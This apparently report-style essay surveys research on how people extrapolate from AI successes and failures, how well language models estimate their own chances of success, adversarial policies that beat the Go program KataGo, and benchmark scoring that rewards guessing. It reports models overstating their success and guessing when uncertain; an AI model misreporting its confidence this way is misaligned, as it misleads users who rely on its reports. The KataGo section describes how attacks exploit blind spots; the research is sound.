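The hard steps in Checker Jumping come closest to meeting all four conditions. Pushkin and Abbé sampled each step 50 times in a puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour. They used a new request for each step and scored it separately, so neither accumulated errors nor a long answer can explain the failures. Their results are good evidence that a model can almost always get one move right and usually get a similar-looking move wrong. But looking eight moves ahead remedies the failures, which shows that even this limit depends on how the system uses the model.

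## How people extrapolate from what they have seen an AI do

A tester can repeat a puzzle 50 times, making it one step harder each time, but most users have seen an AI do only a few things and have to guess from those how it will do on the next task. A hidden limit, or a sudden failure after a run of successes, does harm only if people guess badly. Researchers have measured such guesses in several experiments since 2023, nearly all with models that are now outdated. Newer models may not fail in the same ways, but the experiments are mainly about people, whose habits probably change more slowly.

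### What a single answer changes

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. The participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey did not name a particular model. It collected 18,972 judgments, using 16,347 questions from 79 benchmark tasks. The tasks cover subjects such as mathematics, law and literature, as well as puzzles meant to be hard for language models.

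When the researchers paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimate. To collect more informative cases, the team trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used more of those pairs in each new round of the survey. On 492 pairs kept aside for testing, BERT's predictions scored 0.81 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A method that used only whether the earlier answer was right scored 0.60. People's guesses therefore follow a pattern, much of which can be predicted from the text of the two questions.

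People are more likely to revise their estimate of an AI's ability after a wrong answer than after a right one. BERT's predictions for random pairs of questions put the chances at 46% and 32%. The difficulty of the question also seems to matter. People learn little about whether a model can handle a hard chemistry question from seeing it answer a basic question about colour correctly, but they are more likely to doubt its chemistry if it gets the colour question wrong.

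Extrapolating from one answer to another would be a sensible way to judge a person, but it often fails with a language model. Participants who saw a model do an economics calculation correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 got the economics question right but the arithmetic wrong. It also correctly tracked which football players had swapped positions in one question but failed to in another with almost the same wording.

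### Performance on the questions people choose

A benchmark gives a model the same questions however good or bad it is. If p(x) is the share of question x in the test, and t(x) is 1 when the model answers it correctly and 0 otherwise, the score is the sum of p(x) × t(x) over all questions. Vafa and colleagues replace p(x) with h(x), the share of question x among those that people choose to give this particular model:

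performance on chosen questions = sum of h(x) × t(x)

A better model raises t(x), but it also changes h(x), because people who are impressed by it give it more kinds of work. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker model can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user may correctly conclude that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic, and so get no wrong answers from it. The same user may conclude that the stronger model can do all mathematics. If they then ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

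How much this matters depends on how much the user loses from a wrong answer. With ten questions of each kind, the arithmetic model gives 10 right answers, and the stronger one gives 20 right and 10 wrong. A user who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one does equally well with either model. In Bansal's assembly-line game, a right answer gains the user 4 cents and a wrong one loses them 16. With those payoffs, the user would earn 40 cents with the arithmetic model and lose 80 with the stronger one.

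To compare real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations match a model's answers:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is how likely people think a correct answer is, from 0 to 1. The weight α is the number of right answers that one wrong answer cancels out. The team averaged the formula's value over many questions and divided by the highest possible total. A user with weight α should rely on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1, 90% for α = 9 and 99% for α = 99. The table gives the scores of four of the eight models they tested.

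| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion parameters | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Of eight models, OpenAI's GPT-4 matched people's expectations best at the 50% and 90% thresholds but worst at 99%. Alpaca matched them worst at 50% and best at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

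The reversal is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on wrong answers, so it is close to the average doubt people have about the questions a model gets wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 therefore means that people gave it about a 62% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. This one-point difference could easily be chance, since it comes from the wrong answers in 500 sampled pairs of questions. The beliefs are also BERT's estimates of what people would think. The scores support the more cautious conclusion that people were no better at doubting GPT-4 on the questions it failed than at doubting Alpaca, a far weaker model, on the questions Alpaca failed.

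### Human projection

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation for these guesses, which they call human projection. In their theory, people assume that an agent has a single level of ability and that a task has a single level of difficulty, as item response theory does. A success on a hard task is then strong evidence of ability, and a failure on an easy task is strong evidence against it. People also judge how difficult a task is for an AI partly by how difficult it is for a person:

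perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

The number λ is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

For example, suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to have ability 0 or ability 2, and that its chance of success follows the usual curve with steepness k = 1. The observer sees the agent's result on one task, which is either easy (difficulty −2) or hard (difficulty 4).

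| What the observer sees | Chance that the agent is the abler one |
|---|---|
| Success on the hard task | 87% |
| Success on the easy task | 53% |
| Failure on the hard task | 47% |
| Failure on the easy task | 13% |

These inferences are right for an agent that finds the same tasks hard as people do. If the AI's success is unrelated to how hard people find a task, success on a hard task should count for no more than success on an easy one.

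Dreyfuss and Raux tested the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% of the problems correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so knowing how hard a problem was for people didn't help predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

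People still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that humans find harder. The researchers asked 911 participants how likely ChatGPT was to solve various problems, and 222 others how likely a randomly chosen person was. Expectations of ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest. Participants overrated it on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones. Their estimates fell only half as fast as the estimates for a person, which might mean that people only partly base their expectations of an AI on what humans find hard. But they fell about as fast as the estimates for a person made by the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people. People may therefore think of ChatGPT as a person who is very good at mathematics.

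The participants also updated as the theory predicts. Each saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one more problem, then revised an estimate for a hard problem. In the researchers' regression, a success on one of the hardest problems raised the estimate by about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on one of the easiest problems lowered it by about 5 points more than a failure on one of the hardest, so the effect of difficulty was clearer for successes than for failures.

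### One ability or several

An earlier experiment on trivia questions addressed the theory's other assumption, that people see a single ability behind everything an agent does. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 Mechanical Turk workers answer 16 sets of 12 questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or "an AI system". The AI scores came from versions of two early question-answering systems, UnifiedQA and Zero-shot-CoT. For each topic, the researchers chose versions that scored about as well as the human partners, so any large difference in what participants expected of the two must have come from their beliefs about AI.

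Participants who never learned the true scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Participants who saw the true scores after every set made most of their corrections within the first four to six sets. After 15 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 questions higher than human partners who were just as accurate.

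Participants also expected an AI's abilities in different topics to be much more closely linked than a person's, although the partners' true scores varied between topics to about the same degree for people and AIs. After a first round with one of the weaker AI partners, they lowered their estimates for all four topics by a similar amount, even though they had already been underrating it on mathematics and video games. They did learn something about individual topics, since a statistical model with a separate ability for each topic predicted their estimates better than a model with only one. The single ability in Dreyfuss and Raux's theory is therefore a simplification, though it is closer to how people think about AI than to how they think about each other.

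The expectation that an AI good at one task will be good at others has some basis, since Epoch AI found that models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. But someone who already uses one model needs to know which topics it is weak on, and the expectation misleads them about that.

### Why people hand over everything or nothing

Human projection can lead a firm to use AI for all its tasks or none, even when using it for only some would be most profitable. Suppose a firm has some tasks that people find easy and some that they find hard, and knows how well its staff do both. It gives the AI only the hard tasks. If the AI does better than the staff, a firm that believes in a single general ability and fully projects human difficulty concludes that the AI must also be better at the easy tasks, so it hands those over too. If the AI does worse, the firm concludes that it is less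 able in general and stops using it.

A firm can get stuck using the AI for nothing or for everything. A firm that doesn't use the AI sees no results that could change its mind, as in the abstention trap that Gans describes. A firm that uses the AI for everything will see it do worse than the staff on the easy tasks. But the firm judges the AI by the single level of ability that best explains all the results, so a large advantage on the hard tasks can outweigh a small disadvantage on the easy ones. If the AI improves over time, Dreyfuss and Raux's theory predicts that a firm that judges the AI this way will adopt it later than it should and then use it for too much.

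They tested the theory with the same mathematics problems. Participants worked through 60 problems, half easy for people and half hard. For each one, they chose either a random person or an AI to solve it, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants then decided who would solve a final ten problems of each kind.

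| Final decision | Expected correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| AI for the hard problems, people for the easy ones | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 13.2 |
| People for everything | 10.1 |
| AI for the easy problems, people for the hard ones | 8.9 |

The researchers presented the AI in two ways. One group of 59 participants met "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo, whose sample answers appeared on screen as if someone were typing them. The other 58 met a "black box" that the instructions described without referring to humans. Of those who met Morgan, 34% gave the AI every problem, compared with 15% of those who met the black box. The best decision was more common with the black box (73%) than with Morgan (55%).

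The evidence that the black box makes people less likely to hand everything to the AI is stronger than the evidence that it improves their decisions. In an earlier and larger sample of 309 people, it also reduced the share who gave the AI everything, but it didn't increase the share who made the best decision. Dreyfuss and Raux think those participants misjudged which problems were hard for people, and the researchers labelled the problems more clearly the second time. The black box also made people expect less of the AI from the start, but the difference between the groups remained after the researchers allowed for this.

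Overuse also did little harm in this experiment. Giving the AI everything led to 1.2 fewer correct answers out of 20, while refusing to use it led to 4.3 fewer. Overuse would do far more harm in work where the AI is much worse than people at the easy tasks.

### Mistakes that no person would make

Projection can also make people trust an AI too little, as Dreyfuss and Raux showed with Dewey, a chatbot on the economist Emily Oster's parenting website, ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a stored list and displays an answer that the website's staff have already checked. When it fails, it gives a sound answer to a different question. A parent who asks which car seat to buy may get advice on where in the car to install one, or on which baby food is best. Both answers are useless, but only the first is a mistake a person might plausibly make.

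The researchers found five pairs of real conversations in which Dewey misunderstood the same question in two different ways. Parents rated the two answers in each pair equally useless, but rated one a much more reasonable misunderstanding. Then 905 current or expecting parents read three helpful conversations followed by two failed ones. One group saw reasonable failures and the other saw odd ones.

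The odd failures reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. Participants could then choose between a link to Dewey and a link to a collection of articles. Of those who had seen odd failures, 39% chose Dewey, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones. In the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used Dewey. Because these numbers are so small, the effect on use is much less certain than the effect on choosing the link.

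Dewey shows the stored answer that is closest by its own measure of similarity, which differs from a human one. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that an odd failure is therefore no stronger sign of a bad chatbot than a reasonable failure. Users found most of Dewey's answers very useful, so the parents who turned away from it after an odd failure gave up a good source of advice.

Anthis and colleagues expected a similar result when they compared an AI's errors on easy and hard tasks, but they didn't find one. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions. The researchers planted one, three or five errors, either in the simplest diagrams or in the most complex ones. The participants then wrote instructions for new diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool draw them, earning 50 cents for each success. Their average bid fell from 27 cents after one error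 to 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Several explanations could reconcile this with the results on projection. Dreyfuss and Raux also found only a modest effect of difficulty when the AI failed, and a small effect may not show up in bids. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, errors on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI significantly more than errors on hard ones, even though the bids hardly differed. The diagrams also appeared roughly in order of difficulty, so participants could easily see where the tool failed, whereas the parents who saw Dewey recommend baby food had no pattern to learn. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of errors as long as it is clear.

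Familiarity with AI may also matter. People who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five errors on hard ones, but other participants didn't. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs a separate test.

The bids also depended only weakly on the tool's record. The group that saw the tool succeed in 90% of demonstrations bid 27 cents for a 50-cent reward, and the group that saw it succeed in 50% bid 21 cents. If bidders were indifferent to risk, those bids imply that they expected success rates of 54% and 42%. A 40-point difference in the record thus moved the implied expectation by only 12 points. Caution about losing money or doubts about writing good instructions may have lowered the bids.

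### Choices with no right answer

People also project their own preferences onto AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked participants to make economic decisions, such as how much risk to take or how much money to share, and then to predict what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individual participants also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose what they had chosen. Participants who had used AI more were no more accurate and projected their own choices to about the same degree.

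Participants projected their own choices onto other people about as strongly as they did onto the AI. Their predictions about people were much more accurate, though, because other people's choices were closer to the participants' own.

He and colleagues use a simple model of delegation to show that improving the AI can make such users worse off. In the model, a user's loss grows with the square of the AI's bias, the distance between its choices and those the average person prefers. A user who perceives only half of the bias therefore expects only a quarter of the loss. Suppose this user would lose 1 by deciding alone and 5 by delegating. They expect to lose 1.25 by delegating, so they decide alone. If developers improve the AI until delegating would lose the user 3, the user expects to lose 0.75, delegates the decision and loses 3 instead of 1.

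If the AI improved further, to a cost below 1, delegating would be the right decision. In this model, the dangerous stage is in between, when the AI is good enough that users start relying on it but not yet good enough for that to be the right decision. The arithmetic and calculus example is similar, because users ask the more capable AI questions that it can't answer.

### What happened to the consultants' work

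Most of these experiments measured guesses or small bets, but Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured professional work in the study that introduced the "jagged frontier". Their 758 participants were consultants at Boston Consulting Group, who worked without AI, with GPT-4 as of the end of April 2023, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to writing prompts.

About half of the consultants, 385, developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 tasks, from brainstorming to a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this work well. The other 373 used a spreadsheet and a set of interviews to advise a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The figures in the spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what those figures meant, and GPT-4 tended to give the wrong answer when it received the whole case.

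| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: quality, on a scale of 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Brand case: correct recommendations | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand case: rated coherence of the answer | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe project, consultants with AI also finished 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. On the brand case, the two groups with AI were correct 19 percentage points less often on average than the group without it, a drop of almost a quarter. They also finished sooner, and their recommendations were more coherent. A manager who judged the recommendations by how well they were argued would have preferred those of the less accurate groups. The consultants who had the guide were correct least often, though the gap of about ten points between the two AI groups could be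 chance.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can happen. Language models write fluent, confident prose whether or not the content is correct, so users can mistake fluency for reliability. People short of time may also accept an answer without checking it. Either would explain the consultants' results, and so would projection, since a person who can write such a clear analysis has usually read the interviews carefully. The experiment can't separate these causes because its main results compare the consultants' work, not their expectations of GPT-4.

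The 19 points also don't measure how often AI harms consultants' work in general. The researchers tested and revised the brand case before the experiment to make sure GPT-4 would struggle with it. In One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick wrote that finding such a task was hard because the AI could do so much of what they tried. The result comes from a single case, and current models may well solve it, so a repeat of the experiment would probably need a new task that they get wrong. The study does show that skilled professionals, working in their own field, can follow an AI to a wrong answer that most of them would have avoided alone.

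### Reliable systems and readiness for failure

Researchers were asking whether very reliable systems leave their users unprepared for failures before language models existed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automating the routine part of a job leaves the operator with the rare and difficult cases and less practice handling them. In a laboratory study published in 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people do several cockpit-style tasks at once while an automated system monitored for faults. Participants missed more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied.

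This partly fits the worry about cliffs, because people keep checking a system whose performance varies and check less when it stays the same. But the systems with constant reliability in that study still failed regularly, unlike an AI that is almost perfect up to some difficulty and then almost useless.

Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models go through 1,339 reports from 2015 to 2025 in a public database of AI incidents and mark those in which people relied on a system without checking it enough. These cases became more numerous as more people used AI, and remained a substantial share of reported incidents throughout the decade. But the database doesn't record how often people relied on AI without harm, so it can't show whether people become less careful as systems improve.

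None of the experiments described here varied how steeply an AI's success falls as tasks get harder. Dreyfuss and Raux used an AI whose success didn't depend on human difficulty. When Anthis and colleagues put the errors on hard diagrams, the tool failed on the one, three or five most complex diagrams and succeeded on the rest, so the limit was always sharp and only its position changed. Bansal's experiment came closest to varying the steepness, since it made some of the AI's errors random, but its objects had no scale of difficulty.

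A direct test could use the two systems from the discussion of cliffs, which have the same midpoint but differ in steepness. Participants would watch one system attempt tasks below its limit, then bet on harder ones. The theory of human projection suggests that if people assume every agent's success rate falls as gradually with difficulty as a school pupil's, they will read the sharp system's 80 successes in a row as a sign of great ability and bet heavily on it for tasks just past its limit. Those who watch the gradual system will see about nine failures and bet less. But in Anthis and colleagues' experiment, bids moved far less than the tool's record did. If participants in this test reacted as weakly, even 80 successes might not make them confident enough to lose much.

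## Whether an AI can tell that it is past its limit

People wouldn't have to guess where an AI's limit lies if the AI could tell them. In Gans's bridge example, a user who could see the expected error on each task gained 0.24 per task, while a user who knew only the average gained nothing. The easiest way to get that information would be to ask the AI how likely it is to succeed. Researchers have asked models this before, during and after their work and compared the answers with the results.

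### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose three agents each attempt 100 tasks, complete 50 of them, and state their confidence on every task. The last column uses the payoffs from Bansal's assembly-line game, where accepting a right answer earns 4 cents and accepting a wrong one costs 16. The user takes the agent's confidence at face value and accepts an answer if the stated confidence is above 80%.

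| Agent | Stated confidence | Average confidence | AUROC | User's earnings per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% on every task | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 95% on the 50 tasks it completes, 85% on the 50 it fails | 90% | 1 | −6 cents |
| C | 90% on 50 tasks, of which it completes 45; 10% on the other 50, of which it completes 5 | 50% | 0.9 | 1 cent |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, because it succeeds on half the tasks and gives each task a 50% chance of success. But its estimates are no help in choosing tasks. Agent B is 40 points overconfident, yet it gives every success a higher estimate than every failure. AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half.

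A user who keeps a record of agent B's results will soon notice that it fails whenever it gives 85% confidence. If they accept only the answers it rates at 95%, they earn 2 cents per task, the most anyone can earn from these tasks. A record of past results can therefore correct poor calibration but can't add discrimination, so agent A's user will never earn anything.

### Nine contracts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered language models a series of nine paid contracts, each for a short programming task. For each contract it accepted, a model earned $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it didn't. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. Accepting every contract or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly which tasks it could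 solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Before each decision, the model stated its chance of success, and it could see its earlier contracts and their outcomes. Each model completed 512 series.

All the models were overconfident, and they stayed overconfident after failing about half the contracts they had accepted. Their decisions were still sensible given their estimates. If a contract earns a dollar for success and loses a dollar for failure, a model that estimates an 80% chance of success should accept, because the expected gain is 60 cents. But its real chance is 50%, so it earns nothing on average.

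Some models did better as the series went on. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half the contracts from the fifth one onwards, and its profits rose, but it didn't get better at telling easier tasks from harder ones. It had some of that ability all along, but this didn't help while it accepted nearly everything. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn substantially more. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts and earned about nothing. General ability didn't guarantee learning, since the larger Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

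In a simpler test, the models estimated their chances of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks without attempting them first. Most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models did not improve as they got newer and larger, but Anthropic's Claude models became steadily less overconfident and seemed to get better at telling the two kinds of task apart.

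In a third test, models worked on 499 longer software tasks and estimated their chance of success after every action. The Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, which at first improved their discrimination. Later, it also gradually rose on tasks they went on to fail. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

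Barkan and colleagues did not compare the models with people on these tasks. They cite a study of trivia questions and drawings in which language models told their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better. They also point out that poor self-knowledge limits some of the harm AI can do, because an agent that misjudges its chances in a cyberattack is more likely to fail and be caught.

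### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder software tasks, which required changes to about four files on average. One copy of a model did the work, and another copy estimated the chance of success. The second copy could read the project's files but couldn't run the tests. It gave one estimate before the work began and another after seeing the finished code. In a third setup, it had to look for bugs in the finished code before estimating.

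| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

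All three models' estimates separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, although the models had less information beforehand. With only 100 tasks, none of the differences is statistically significant. One possible reason for the differences is that finished code looks convincing. For one change to a web browser, the estimated chance of success was 45% before the work, because the worker would have to know the exact name of a setting that it couldn't look up. After the work, the code looked plausible and the estimate rose to 82%, but the code failed.

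Looking for bugs reduced the overconfidence of all three models. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount on good and bad code, so the search made it more cautious but no better at telling the two apart. A standard statistical correction of its ordinary estimates improved its calibration far more. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected estimates have to stay close to 35% on every task, so the model ends up much like agent A. The other two models lowered their estimates more on bad code than on good, which suggests they had found real problems, though this difference could also be due to chance.

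The researchers also asked for estimates when the work was a quarter, half and three quarters done. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, while its true success rate was 27%. The estimates fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. At the last two points the model's AUROC was 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from chance, although the averages alone could suggest that it was coming to recognise its failures.

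Asking several models didn't help much either. Before starting work, the three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. This agreement mostly reflected shared optimism, since Gemini predicted success almost every time and the three could rarely agree on failure. After looking for bugs, they agreed on only 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those cases.

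### Models from the second half of 2026

Several studies published since September 2026 have tested newer models. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from a compiled copy and its documentation, without internet access, and then rate their own work from 0 to 100. Hidden tests gave the real score. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) asked models questions about a folder of invented financial documents. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked for an estimate before each of 189 tasks that agents carry out by typing computer commands. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six models propose experiments based on recent research papers and forecast whether each result would pass a threshold the model had set.

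| Task | Model | Stated confidence compared with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding programs | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | about 20 points too high |
| Rebuilding programs | GPT-5.6 Sol | too high |
| Rebuilding programs | Claude Opus 5 | usually more than 10 points too low |
| Financial documents | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 98% stated, about 82% right |
| Financial documents | Claude Fable 5 | close to the result |
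| Typed commands | GLM-5.2 | 13 to 15 points too high |
| Typed commands | Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, two small models | 22 to 41 points too high |
| Forecasts of experiments | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | too high |
| Forecasts of experiments | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 | too low |

The gap has narrowed since Kaddour and colleagues measured it at 34 to 55 points after the work. The improvement is clearest for Anthropic's models, which now often understate their chances, continuing a trend that Barkan and colleagues saw in 2025. OpenAI's models still overstate theirs. These comparisons are rough because the studies used different tasks and questions. Even within the program-rebuilding study, the older models rated themselves as part of the task, while the newer ones answered a separate question.

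Part of the improvement may also come from the models' higher success rates. A model that always gives itself an 85% chance of success looks badly overconfident if it completes a third of its tasks and slightly underconfident if it completes nearly all of them. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.8% on the rebuilt programs, so it could hardly have overestimated itself. In Kanke's study, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol set stricter thresholds than the two Claude models, and results passed the threshold in 25% of their sound experiments, compared with 52% for the Claude models. A forecaster who always said 40% would count as overconfident about the GPT experiments and underconfident about the Claude ones.

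Users most need the estimate to drop when a task is beyond the model, and the evidence on this is less encouraging. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s on several rebuilt programs whose real scores were below 50%. When Sol and Claude Opus 5 tried to rebuild PHP, a programming language, both could tell that the work had gone badly, but they rated it at around 70% when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

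Sánchez's audit shows that an AI's confidence can match its accuracy on easy questions but not on harder ones. On an easy quiz about charts, Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and got 97.1% right. On the financial documents, it was just as confident, but its accuracy was 15 points lower. With only the relevant documents in the folder, it correctly answered every question that needed two linked look-ups but only two thirds of those that needed five. Sánchez, who works at a company, did the audit alone and found that several of its conclusions depend on how strictly the answers are graded.

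Suvarna and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared two sets of tasks. All three models gave lower estimates of their chances on the harder set, but their success rates dropped further, so they were 2 to 3 points more overconfident there. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none of its 32.

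### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

The best-studied blind spot is in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player removes a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and it searches through possible continuations before each move.

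Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo. The program could query KataGo's network but couldn't see inside it, and its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's. Its first successful trick made KataGo end the game too early, but only when KataGo searched little or not at all. The researchers blocked that trick and trained the attacker again. It then learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which it surrounded and captured.

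| Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker plays so badly that human amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the team learned the ring strategy from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat almost any opponent.

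For most of a losing game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and often the estimate collapsed only one move before the attacker captured the ring. The same estimate is accurate in KataGo's ordinary games against itself, so checking its average calibration would not have revealed the problem. More search helped KataGo judge these positions, but the search relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

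KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. After this, the original attacker hardly ever won. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against a May 2023 version of KataGo, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained attackers beat each of them:

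- **More practice on ring positions.** One attacker won 65% of games against KataGo's version of December 2023, at 4,096 positions per move. Another won 56% against the version of May 2024, at 65,536 positions. A third found a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing, and won 91% of games against the December version, but only when KataGo searched much less.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the defended program could beat all the earlier attackers. An attacker trained on less than 5% as much computing as the defender still won 81% of games at 512 positions per move, though only 4% at 4,096. The attacker from the final round won 42% at 65,536.
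- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, and its developer had suggested that this made large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. An attacker won 78% of games against it, at 65,536 positions per move.

The defences did make attacks harder and more resource-intensive. But most of the new attacks were variants of the ring, all of which people find about equally easy to defend against. Since the type of network made no difference, Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method. When a program learns by playing itself, a weakness that both sides share rarely shows up, because neither side has learned to exploit it.

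### Scoring that rewards guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame hallucination partly on how developers test and train models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

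Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the rule in the instructions. To encourage a model to answer only when it is more than t confident, a test should deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance that the answer is right, answering earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The assembly-line game follows the same rule with a t of 80%. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. Kalai and colleagues print 2, an error that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects.

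Suppose a model is certain of 60 answers out of 100 and has a 25% chance of being right on each of the other 40.

| Confidence threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if it guesses on the 40 | Score if it abstains on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary test) | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 75% | 3 | −20 | 60 |
| 90% | 9 | −200 | 60 |

On an ordinary test, a model that guesses scores higher than one that answers "I don't know," so developers who aim for high scores will end up with models that guess.

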